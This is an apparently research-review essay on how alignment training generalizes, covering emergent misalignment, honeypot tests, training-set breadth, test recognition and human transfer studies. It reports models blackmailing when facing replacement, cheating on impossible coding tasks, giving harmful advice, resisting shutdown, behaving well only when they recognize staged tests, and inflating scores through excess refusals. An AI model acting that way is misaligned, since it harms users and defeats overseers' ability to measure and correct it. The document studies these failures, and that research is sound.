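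The control used the multi-domain conversations, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if health conversations alone were scored for helpfulness. The researchers' check on refusals also used the multi-domain model, which refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. When the researchers counted only requests that neither model refused, most of the improvements remained, but those on deceptive reasoning and scheming almost disappeared. More frequent refusals could also explain some of the health-trained model's improvement on deceptive reasoning.

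### How both results can hold

The two training sets were narrow in different ways. Anthropic's scenarios covered subjects as different as ship repair and record keeping, but they all posed much the same problem, a goal that the assistant could reach by doing something wrong. OpenAI's conversations were all about health, but they probably posed a greater variety of problems. In the multi-domain dataset, for example, there is one health conversation where the assistant should retract a claim it cannot verify about a medical trial, and another where it should warn someone about stopping a medication too quickly.

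For honesty, the subject of a conversation is mostly irrelevant, while the kind of pressure on the speaker may matter a great deal. A model that learns to admit what it can't verify in medicine has learned something it can use when it can't solve a programming task. A model that learns to turn down sabotage and blackmail has practiced recognizing a particular kind of temptation. If this is right, a set of training situations can cover few subjects and still be broad in the kinds of pressure it includes. This is a conjecture that neither team tested.

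What the examples taught also mattered in both experiments, even when the number of situations stayed roughly the same. Anthropic got very different results from the same kind of scenario when the responses included better reasoning, and OpenAI got no significant improvement from its conversations when it changed the rewards.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the teams asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a model did better than it would have with standard training. Anthropic was more concerned with whether misbehavior remained in situations far from the training data. A model can improve on standard training and still misbehave in those situations. OpenAI's health-trained model, for instance, improved greatly on impossible coding tasks but still scored only 0.400 out of 1.

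The training method is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic's prompts had similar effects in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used. Bad behavior learned in narrow training can also spread to other situations under either method.

### When narrow training spreads harm

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found the harmful counterpart of OpenAI's result. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

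Training on code did not by itself cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the answers still contained security flaws, but a teacher who asks for flawed code to show a class has no reason to feel deceived. What the model learned apparently depended on what the flawed code implied about its writer.

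Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and trained models on wrong answers to them. Training on wrong answers in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect, so here too the content of the responses mattered more than the situations.

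Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. This is informative because a reward is just a number, whereas an example response contains many details a model could imitate. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model already had some representation of misaligned behavior that a simple signal could bring out.

The researchers looked for that representation by comparing the network's internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is the best evidence that narrow training can change something general, because they changed the feature directly rather than only observing it.

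Training in one field, such as health, can make a model's behavior elsewhere better or worse, depending on what the responses teach. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.35 on a benchmark of medical conversations and by 0.46 on general questions about alignment.

### What determines how far the harm spreads

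If narrow training simply turned the model into a villain, it should behave badly everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it doesn't. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 ordinary user prompts. Using the original model's internal activity, they measured how far each prompt was from the center of the training data:

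distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before this training, the correlation was only −0.07.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best-performing network layer. In the three advice datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to respond also tended to be closer to the training data. That freedom may therefore explain part of the pattern in those datasets, though not for insecure code.

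The distance also depends on format, not just subject matter. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. Training on bad medical advice may affect answers about money or boredom partly because all of these are requests for advice from a chatbot. Anthropic found the same limit with good behavior, which carried over poorly from ordinary chat to work with software tools. OpenAI's improvement in coding after training on health conversations fits this explanation less well.

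Li and colleagues argue that their results count against a general evil persona. For comparison, they instructed the original models to act evil, and on average this misbehavior had almost no relation to a prompt's distance from the training data. But the models differed widely, and in one of the four the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona could also become more active in prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same decline with distance.

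Other 2026 research also points to the data and the pretrained model:

- **How well the model learns the bad examples.** Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models which fitted the narrow training data more closely usually became more misaligned elsewhere.
- **What pretraining left behind.** The same researchers compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions on 1,414 common user questions. The two tended to do badly on the same questions, but the average correlation was only 0.30, which corresponds to about 9 percent of the variation. Falling back on pretraining may therefore explain some of the misbehavior, but probably not most of it.
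- **The dataset.** Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of misbehavior. The choice of dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehavior. In the part of the data they set aside for testing, training led to a meaningful increase in only about 22 percent of cases, although some of the datasets were harmless or contained only a fraction of bad examples.
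- **Superficial features.** In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because good and bad responses differed in length. With lengths equalized, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had restored good behavior with about 200 harmless examples, and it would be worth checking whether length played a part there too.

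Chen and colleagues also had an AI read each dataset and rate how coherently it pushed a model toward each kind of misbehavior. Each dataset's highest rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of kinds that increased. Datasets that push strongly toward one kind of misbehavior therefore tend to increase others too, as we would expect if the kinds shared an underlying trait.

### Is there a general trait?

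The general-trait hypothesis says that narrow training can move a tendency that affects behavior in many situations. In its simplest form, the effect of training on evaluation *j* is

change in score = aⱼ × g + lⱼ

Here *g* is the change in the shared trait, *aⱼ* is how strongly the evaluation depends on that trait, and *lⱼ* is whatever the model learned that applies only to that evaluation. Anthropic's first honeypot training would have a small *g* and a larger *l* on the honeypots, while OpenAI's health training would have a larger *g*.

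If such a trait exists and models differ in it, a model that does well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Two 2026 analyses tested this and also calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

| | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, all from OpenAI | 24, from nine providers |
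| What they compared | 33 separate evaluations | 37 behaviors in one benchmark |
| Average correlation | 0.107 | 0.540 |
| Share explained by the first component | 28.2% | 60.2% |

OpenAI's average correlation of 0.107 is higher than chance would produce, since randomly shuffled scores gave values between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95 percent of trials. But two evaluations with that correlation share only about 1 percent of their variation, so one score is almost useless for predicting the other.

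Some arithmetic helps to interpret the first component. If every pair of *n* evaluations had the same correlation *r*, the component would explain

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors, the formula gives 55 percent, close to the 60.2 percent they found, so their results look much like what a single shared factor would produce. For OpenAI's 33 evaluations, it gives 13 percent, well below the reported 28.2. Much of that difference is chance, because with so few models even shuffled scores gave 15.3 to 20.8 percent. Clusters of similar evaluations, such as two that both measure flattery of users, probably account for some of the rest.

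The two analyses may differ so much because of the models they included. OpenAI's models all come from one developer, and correlations shrink when the models being compared are alike. Petrova and Burden's models scored from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5, and this wider spread makes a shared factor easier to see. Their method may also exaggerate that factor, since a single AI judge scored all 37 behaviors, and any bias toward a model's style would raise that model's scores on all of them. OpenAI's evaluations used many formats and graders.

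More capable models may also do better at everything. In Petrova and Burden's data, the shared factor correlated at 0.72 with a general capability index, which would account for about half of the factor's variation. Adjusting for capability lowered OpenAI's average correlation from 0.107 to 0.063, still slightly above chance.

Even a strong correlation between good behaviors across models wouldn't prove that training one improves the rest. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may train for many good behaviors at once. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on privacy, and its models would score well on both even if the two were unrelated inside the network.

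Training experiments are better evidence because they change one thing and measure the others. OpenAI's health experiment supports a shared trait, since most evaluations improved together, although by very different amounts. Anthropic's honeypot training shows that narrow training doesn't always change that trait. Domingues and colleagues found evidence that a single trait doesn't explain everything when they fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Fine-tuned models with nearly equal overall rates of misbehavior often showed quite different mixes of these kinds. If training changed only one trait, models with the same starting point and equal overall rates should misbehave in the same ways. Part of the variation could reflect differences between the original models or chance, since the researchers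 ran each combination only once.

In Petrova and Burden's benchmark, 36 of the 37 behaviors rose with the shared factor. The exception was self-preservation, which is also relevant to blackmail. Its relation to the factor was slightly negative (−0.113), though with 24 models that is too small to distinguish from no relation. The result gives a developer little reason to expect that a model that scores well on the other behaviors will also accept being shut down.

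## What widening the situations in alignment training adds

If training on conversations about health alone can improve a model's behavior in coding, a developer may wonder whether conversations about other subjects are worth adding. In 2026, OpenAI tested a much wider training set, Anthropic changed the context around requests it already had, and a team at Apple and Johns Hopkins University drew increasing numbers of training tasks from a fixed set of scenarios. All three changes helped, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of breadth at a fixed budget.

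### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

For OpenAI's multi-domain experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a language model to write training conversations, each combining one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown), and the domains range from law to creative writing. A conversation about truthfulness might involve separating measured results from assumed ones in a scientific analysis, and one about planning for possible harm might involve new firmware for warehouse robots.

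The researchers asked for situations with competing values, conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so that neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be a good response. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. As in the health-only experiment, the new conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning, and a comparison model was trained only on standard data.

On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Corrigibility rose from 0.264 to 0.468, which is still below half the maximum even though it was trained directly. The multi-domain model also did better on 44 of 53 independently developed evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

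One improvement was on a test of deception while using software tools, although the new conversations did not specifically train good behavior with tools. The gain is smaller than it appears because the model refused 30.6 percent of these requests, compared with 14.5 percent for the comparison model. On requests that neither model refused, the score rose from 0.050 to 0.122, which is still very low.

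The added conversations did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent. The size of the programming gain is surprising, since the model received 5 percent less standard training. Perhaps a model that cheats less solves more problems properly. The training may also have improved reasoning in general, in which case some of the alignment gains may have come from better reasoning rather than better values.

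### Leaving out health and science

The multi-domain data included conversations about health, so direct practice could explain the improvement on health evaluations. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model without the health and science conversations, keeping the trait data at 5 percent of training. It still outperformed the comparison model on health and mental-health evaluations, by amounts the researchers describe as similar. They plot four of these evaluations for this model. They also report improvement on nine of ten, seven of them significant, but that count seems to be for the model trained on all twelve domains.

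This result is good evidence of transfer between subjects but weaker evidence of transfer between kinds of behavior, because a doctor's scoring criteria and a lawyer's may both reward admitting uncertainty and avoiding irreversible harm. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluations may share such features with the training traits, and they consider this part of the general-trait hypothesis from the previous section.

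They also tested whether the improved behavior was harder to undo. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations by 0.251 and the multi-domain model's by 0.119. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally. But the multi-domain model had trained on health conversations, so this doesn't show that breadth made the difference.

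The researchers also fine-tuned the multi-domain model on bad medical advice, as in the previous section's experiment. Its score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the model without reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning of any kind might have provided some of that protection.

### Twelve domains compared with one

The multi-domain model gained an average of 9.1 points across 53 evaluations, and the health-only model gained an average of 11.3 across 19. These averages do not show that narrower training worked better, because they cover different sets of evaluations. The larger set includes health evaluations that the smaller one leaves out.

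Jagadeesh and colleagues did use at least four of the same evaluations for both models, but they report no direct comparison. For three of the four, they give scores that can be set side by side, although the multi-domain scores count only requests that neither the model nor its comparison model refused:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Health only, all requests | Twelve domains, requests neither model refused |
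|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 to 0.400 | 0.145 to 0.364 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 to 0.663 | 0.613 to 0.610 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 to 0.877 | 0.858 to 0.881 |

The coding row is the most informative because refusals are rare there, removing at most about 5 percent of requests. Even with full marks on every missing request, the multi-domain model would score at most 0.396 on all coding requests, compared with the health-only model's 0.400. This gives no sign that training on twelve domains reduced cheating more than training on one, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In the other two rows, refusals are common enough to affect the comparison.

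Both models received the same amount of training, with 5 percent of it on the new conversations, so scoring them on the same full set of evaluations would come close to isolating the effect of breadth. But the researchers describe the health-only conversations as similar to OpenAI's usual health training data, so the two sets of conversations may differ in more than the number of domains.

### The same requests in new surroundings

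A developer can also widen a training set without writing any new requests. Kutasov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 some initial supervised training, then ran reinforcement learning on several mixtures of safety data. The original data covered many topics but nearly always took the same form: a user made a harmful request or tried to get around the model's safeguards, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) was short or missing.

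For the wider mixtures, the researchers added definitions of software tools to some of these conversations and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but kept the users' requests the same. The tools were never needed and a human user was always present, so the new training situations were still quite unlike the honeypot evaluations, in which the model works on its own.

Even so, the model improved faster on the honeypots when the training included these altered conversations. The researchers call the effect small but significant in their results, although they write in the introduction that the training "substantially reduced" misbehavior. The more cautious description seems safer. Faster improvement doesn't establish that the model would end up behaving better after longer training, but it is valuable to a developer with a limited training budget.

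The result is consistent with Claude having learned to behave well mainly in ordinary chat. If tool definitions never appear in safety training, the model may learn that the training does not apply when they are present. Including unused tools in safety training breaks this association with little extra effort.

The training data also added new system prompts along with the tool definitions. Some of these prompts described circumstances that were supposed to make the harmful request acceptable, which changed the setting of the request but also made the right response harder to work out. The improvement could therefore have come from practice with harder cases. Separate runs, one with only the tools and one with only the new prompts, would help to distinguish these explanations.

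### More tasks from the same scenarios

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on depth in *SIGMA*, a method in which a model writes and grades its own alignment training. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that can already reason at length, and a model spec adapted largely from Claude's constitution. Qwen first wrote 935 seed scenarios, each describing a broad situation with a good and a bad way to act.

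The model then turned each seed into pairs of training tasks. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical but differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorized an action. These pairs are separating situations of the kind recommended in an earlier section. In separate calls, the same model checked the tasks and sent faulty ones back for revision.

To study the amount of data, the researchers kept the seeds fixed and ran the task-writing process one, two, four or eight times per seed. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set and tested it on four benchmarks:

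| Task-writing runs per seed | Harmful tool use (lower is better) | Unethical actions when facing replacement (lower is better) | Power-seeking (lower is better) | Correct answers under pushback (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 22.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 84.2 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 18.4 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 17.1 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 3.8 | 19.7 | 86.3 |

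One run per seed produced most of the benefit. On the test where an AI email agent faces replacement, one run lowered the rate of unethical actions by 69 percentage points, and eight runs lowered it by only 6 more. Two runs did better than eight on three of the four benchmarks, probably partly by chance, since there is no obvious reason for extra data of this kind to make a model worse. The replacement test also covers just three scenarios, and most of the misbehavior that remained after one run was blackmail in one of them.

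This experiment varied the number of runs per seed but kept the number of seeds the same, so it doesn't compare breadth and depth at a fixed budget. Eight runs per seed produced about eight times as much data as one, and because each model trained on its data once, the larger sets also meant more training steps. A fairer test would compare one run for each of the 935 seeds with eight runs for each of 117 seeds, since both would give about the same number of tasks.

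Extra tasks from the same seed could test different principles, because each run used a randomly chosen section of the model spec. Whether they count as more examples of one situation or as several similar situations depends partly on how "situation" is defined. Either way, writing more tasks from the same seeds soon stopped helping.

The averaging formula from the first section predicts this, because more depth can't make up for too few situations or for situations unlike the test. The experiment can't show which of these limited the model, because it varied neither the number of seeds nor where they came from. There was also little misbehavior left to remove on the replacement test.

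### The quality of the tasks

Other comparisons in the same paper suggest that the content of the tasks can matter more than their number. In a reinforcement learning version of the training, Zhang and colleagues used the first draft of each task instead of the version the model had checked and revised, and kept the seeds and training settings the same. Unethical actions on the replacement test rose from 9.0 to 20.3 percent, a larger difference than that between one run per seed and eight.

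The researchers also fine-tuned the model on about 1,900 examples from STAR-1, an existing safety dataset, and a companion set of harmless requests. One run per seed could supply about as many examples, at two tasks for each of 935 seeds. The model trained on the existing data still took unethical actions 27.2 percent of the time on the replacement test, compared with 9.8 percent after training on one run per seed. The two training sets covered different subjects, contained different kinds of responses and were used with different training recipes, so breadth may not explain the gap. But the sets were similar in size, so the amount of data can't be the main explanation.

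### Data size across 1,449 training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives a wider view of whether more data helps. AI agents searched for ways to fix ten problems in small open models, including flattery, deception and power-seeking. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and each had about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

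The researchers could estimate training-set size for 1,449 of the methods. For seven of the ten problems, size had almost no relation to how well a method worked, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. Power-seeking was the clear exception, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The worst tenth of methods for that problem used 286 examples on average, and the best tenth used 530. The correlation was similar for hallucination, but nearly all methods used about the same amount of data.

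Adding data to a given method could still help despite this pattern, because the better methods also differed in how they trained the model and which examples they kept. The time limit may also have hidden some of the value of data, since a larger training set leaves less time to go over each example. Still, successful methods did not generally depend on large training sets, at least for small models and problems with established tests.

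In a further experiment, the agents post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one on simulated conversations that probed for all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, but the agents were optimizing for those same ten problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems they were not looking for.

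### Choosing a method with more than one test

Breadth also matters in the tests a developer uses to choose among training methods. Chen and colleagues normally scored each method on three to five benchmarks. When they used only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to take control of a model, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other.

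The researchers repeated this with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Three teams of agents each worked with a different benchmark, and each team's best method barely changed the average score on the other benchmarks. By contrast, when the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks, their top methods improved the score on another benchmark they had never seen, for all ten problems. A varied training set may therefore be of limited use if the developer keeps adjusting it to pass a single test.

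### When the effects fade with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows that a very large training set can still have mostly local effects. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. They trained a second model on documents in which the AI acts badly, and prepared a third without midtraining. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

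The effects depended on how close the test was to the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order, with the one trained on good behavior first. The gaps were smaller on questions taken from a textbook, which were a little further from the training documents.
- In ordinary chat, the models trained on good and bad behavior scored about the same on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model with no midtraining.
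- On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents were of several kinds, including news articles, lectures and film plots. But telling a story in a different kind of document doesn't give a model practice in acting well itself, so most of this variety may have mattered little for the later tests.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior in honeypots. But the two agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's model trained on good behavior did better than the one trained on bad behavior, and both did substantially better than the model with no midtraining. The researchers suggest that even the documents about bad behavior might have helped by making the model more alert to ethical problems.

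They also warn against reading too much into the negative results, because they tried only one kind of document and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Safety training after this stage might have preserved or strengthened the effects. The study is therefore evidence against relying on a large volume of stories alone, but not against midtraining in general.

### A proposal to train on the most consequential decisions

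*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should deliberately train models on the decisions they most worry about. Its example is a neural network that learns to recognize forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between the training examples, and a fork with six falls just outside them on one dimension. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below in unusual light, is much further away. According to the post, training a chatbot and hoping that it would run the world well is a leap of this last kind.

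The post recommends broadening training in two ways. The first is to add new kinds of decisions, which varies the features that matter to the right choice. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model might realize that it could influence people to run the world in ways they would like better. The second is to vary details that should not change the right decision, such as context and length, as with Anthropic's unused tools.

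Most training would still focus on ordinary use, with a small share spread thinly over these rarer situations. OpenAI's 5 percent share of difficult conversations is similar, but those conversations were mostly about everyday professional problems, not about a model escaping control, so the results support the proposal only indirectly.

The author sees a danger in training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. If most of its training rewards seeking power and a small part teaches it to call itself a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well might eventually decide that this description is false. Broader training would then give developers false confidence. The author offers no experiment on this and admits that nobody has a clear account of what such a system's true goal would be.

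Replies to the post questioned whether the proposal was practical. One reader asked how to identify the relevant dimensions of a text, and pointed out that a model's internal representations have so many dimensions that covering slightly more of the space could require vastly more data. But as an earlier section argued, separating the intended rule from wrong ones takes far fewer situations than filling the space. The author agreed that nobody knows how to map these dimensions, but expected them to include both honesty and narrower traits, such as honesty when someone can check, that training might strengthen instead.

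Another reader asked why a developer with a process for generating good decisions in new situations would not use it while the model is running. The author replied that the behavior takes less compute to produce once it is trained in, and that training may be more reliable than instructions that a capable model could disregard. The two approaches can also be combined.

### When a model recognizes staged situations

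The most damaging reply was that Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the training had made the model better at recognizing tests. The author conceded that this was bad news and guessed that the training situations had been too few and too alike. Sonnet 4.5 did train on scenarios resembling the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues do not report how this affected its ability to recognize tests, so the claim that the training improved that ability is plausible but unproven.

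Recognition matters because it can lower the measured rate of misbehavior without changing what a model does in real use. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves at rate *m* when it takes the situation to be real. If it recognizes a share *p* of tests, then

measured misbehavior = (1 − p) × m

With *m* at 27.5 percent, a model that recognizes a fifth of its tests has a measured rate of 22 percent. If training raises *p*, the share of tests it recognizes, to four fifths, the measured rate falls to 5.5 percent, even though the model behaves the same in real situations.

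Adding more staged situations doesn't necessarily solve this. They may cover different subjects but all have an invented company, unusually complete evidence and one tempting way to do wrong. The rule "behave well when the situation looks staged" would then fit every situation in the set, as "be honest when observed" did in the earlier example. Varying the surroundings might remove some of these clues, but a model that writes all the scenarios may leave others that the developer doesn't notice.

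Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments on larger models by rejecting any training method that made the model more likely to say it was in a test. This check would miss a model that learned to respond differently to staged situations without mentioning that it had recognized them.

Tests based on real conversations are harder to recognize. Jagadeesh and colleagues drew 16 of their 53 evaluations from actual use of OpenAI's products. The multi-domain model did better on 14 of the 16, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. That is good evidence that some of the improvement carries over to real use. The overall average gain of 9.1 points implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37 evaluations, roughly three times as large. Recognition could explain part of the difference, but so could other factors, such as how much room for improvement each test left.

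Training on real conversations would also remove many of the signs that a situation is staged. But ordinary users rarely ask a model to escape its developer's control, so the consequential decisions in the LessWrong proposal are the hardest to find in real data.

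## Teaching the reasons instead of adding situations

A developer who can't find or stage the situations that matter most can instead teach the model the reasons behind good behavior and rely on it to work out how to act in those situations. Teachers face a similar choice between explaining a principle and setting more exercises. Psychologists have studied that choice for more than a century, starting with a famous but poorly documented experiment.

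### Aiming at a target under water

In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims at where the target seems to be will miss. One group heard an explanation of this bending, called refraction, while the other learned only by throwing. With the target 12 inches down, the groups did about equally well. When the depth changed to 4 inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

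Depth is a relevant dimension in this task, and both groups had practiced at only one depth. The explanation seems to have helped in the way that practice at a second depth might have. But Judd didn't report the number of boys, their scores or the wording of the explanation, and he matched the groups by teachers' opinions of the boys' brightness. Nobody can tell how large the effect was, or whether it was more than chance.

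Hendrickson and Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 eighth-grade boys, 30 in each of three groups. They used an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. Each boy fired at a target under 6 inches of water until he hit the center three times in a row, then did the same at 2 inches. One group read an explanation of refraction. Another read the same explanation plus one sentence about how deeper water puts an object further from its image. The control group read nothing.

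For a boy of average height, the target appeared 3.11 inches from its real position at the first depth and 1.04 inches at the second, which gives roughly

apparent shift = 0.52 × depth

A boy who kept using his correction for the 6-inch depth would therefore miss by about 2 inches at the new depth, three times the error allowed for a hit.

| Group | Average shots to master 6 inches | Average shots to master 2 inches | Improvement |
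|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with the sentence about depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that knowing the theory helped transfer, but the boys with the fullest explanation barely increased their lead over the control group, from 1.37 shots at the first depth to 1.40 at the second. The explanation may have helped them find where to aim at any depth without helping them carry over what they had learned. This is uncertain, because only the 1.40 difference was clearly larger than chance would usually produce.

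Later researchers studied whether people should be told a rule or discover it for themselves. In 1958 Haslerud and Meyers had 76 college students translate a sentence into 20 codes. They stated the rule for half of the codes and had the students work out the rule from an example for the other half. The students got about 8.6 of the 10 stated codes right and 5.3 of the 10 they had to work out. A week later, the students had to recognize the same codes in new sentences. Scores on the stated codes fell to about 7.7, while scores on the others rose to about 8.0.

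Haslerud and Meyers took this as strong support for discovery. But the students ended up almost equally good at both kinds of code, and the second test was multiple choice, which would raise scores on codes they had never worked out. The result does show that a stated rule can greatly improve performance at first and give little advantage a week later.

### One story or two

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) compared stating a principle with giving a second example of it. They used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 percent of people find this solution without help.

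In the experiments, people read a story before trying to solve a problem with the same kind of solution. One story was about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads. When people read only one story, Gick and Holyoak tried to bring out the principle by asking for a summary, stating the principle in words or showing a diagram of it, but none of these helped much. People did better when they had to read and compare two different stories.

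That left open whether the second story or the comparison was responsible. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) separated the two in an experiment with 77 students. Some students read two stories with the relevant solution, and others read one such story and an unrelated one. Half of each group described how their stories were alike. All the students then tried the puzzle, first without a hint and then with a hint to use the stories.

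| Group | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two relevant stories, with comparison | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant story, with comparison | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant story, no comparison | 25% | 30% |

A second story improved spontaneous transfer only if students compared it with the first. Yet students who read two stories without comparing them did as well as the others after receiving the hint. They had evidently learned enough to solve the puzzle but hadn't noticed that the stories applied. The groups had only 19 or 20 students each, so the difference between 47 and 16 percent is six students.

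The benefit was also easily lost. In a second experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak put a half-hour questionnaire between the stories and the puzzle. Only 11 percent of the students who had compared the stories solved the puzzle before the hint, about as many as would with no story, but after the hint the total rose to 71 percent. In later experiments, people used the principle unprompted in a new setting a week later, but this took three stories, detailed questions about the principle and a small change to the wording of the puzzle.

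The human evidence therefore gives little support to replacing examples with a stated principle. It gives better support to using several examples and making the learner work out what they have in common. It also suggests that alignment training could produce a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong but fails to apply that knowledge during a task where nobody mentions ethics.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

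In Anthropic's most efficient dataset against this kind of failure, only the user faces a temptation, and the assistant gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one, the security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act on a larger share of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a new limit, suggests ways to speed up the approval process, and asks why an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers.

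Claude produced the conversations from sections of its constitution. It wrote a scenario and a user message, revised the message, and drafted a response under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the finished conversations and on versions that left out one of the steps.

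| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the user's message | not reported | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the response | not reported | 19% |

In the last row, training on advice about the same kinds of dilemma, but without the final rewrite, removed only 3 of the 22 percentage points, even though Claude had written those responses under instructions to follow the constitution. Covering the right situations apparently helped little until the responses reasoned closely from the principles, much as OpenAI's difficult conversations helped little when the rewards were for general helpfulness.

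Comparing 3 million tokens with 85 million probably overstates the saving in situations. The honeypot transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so 85 million tokens would be about 28,000 transcripts. The advice conversation that Anthropic published as a random example has roughly 1,200 tokens. If that is typical, the 3-million-token dataset has about 2,500 conversations, and the saving is about 11-fold instead of 28-fold.

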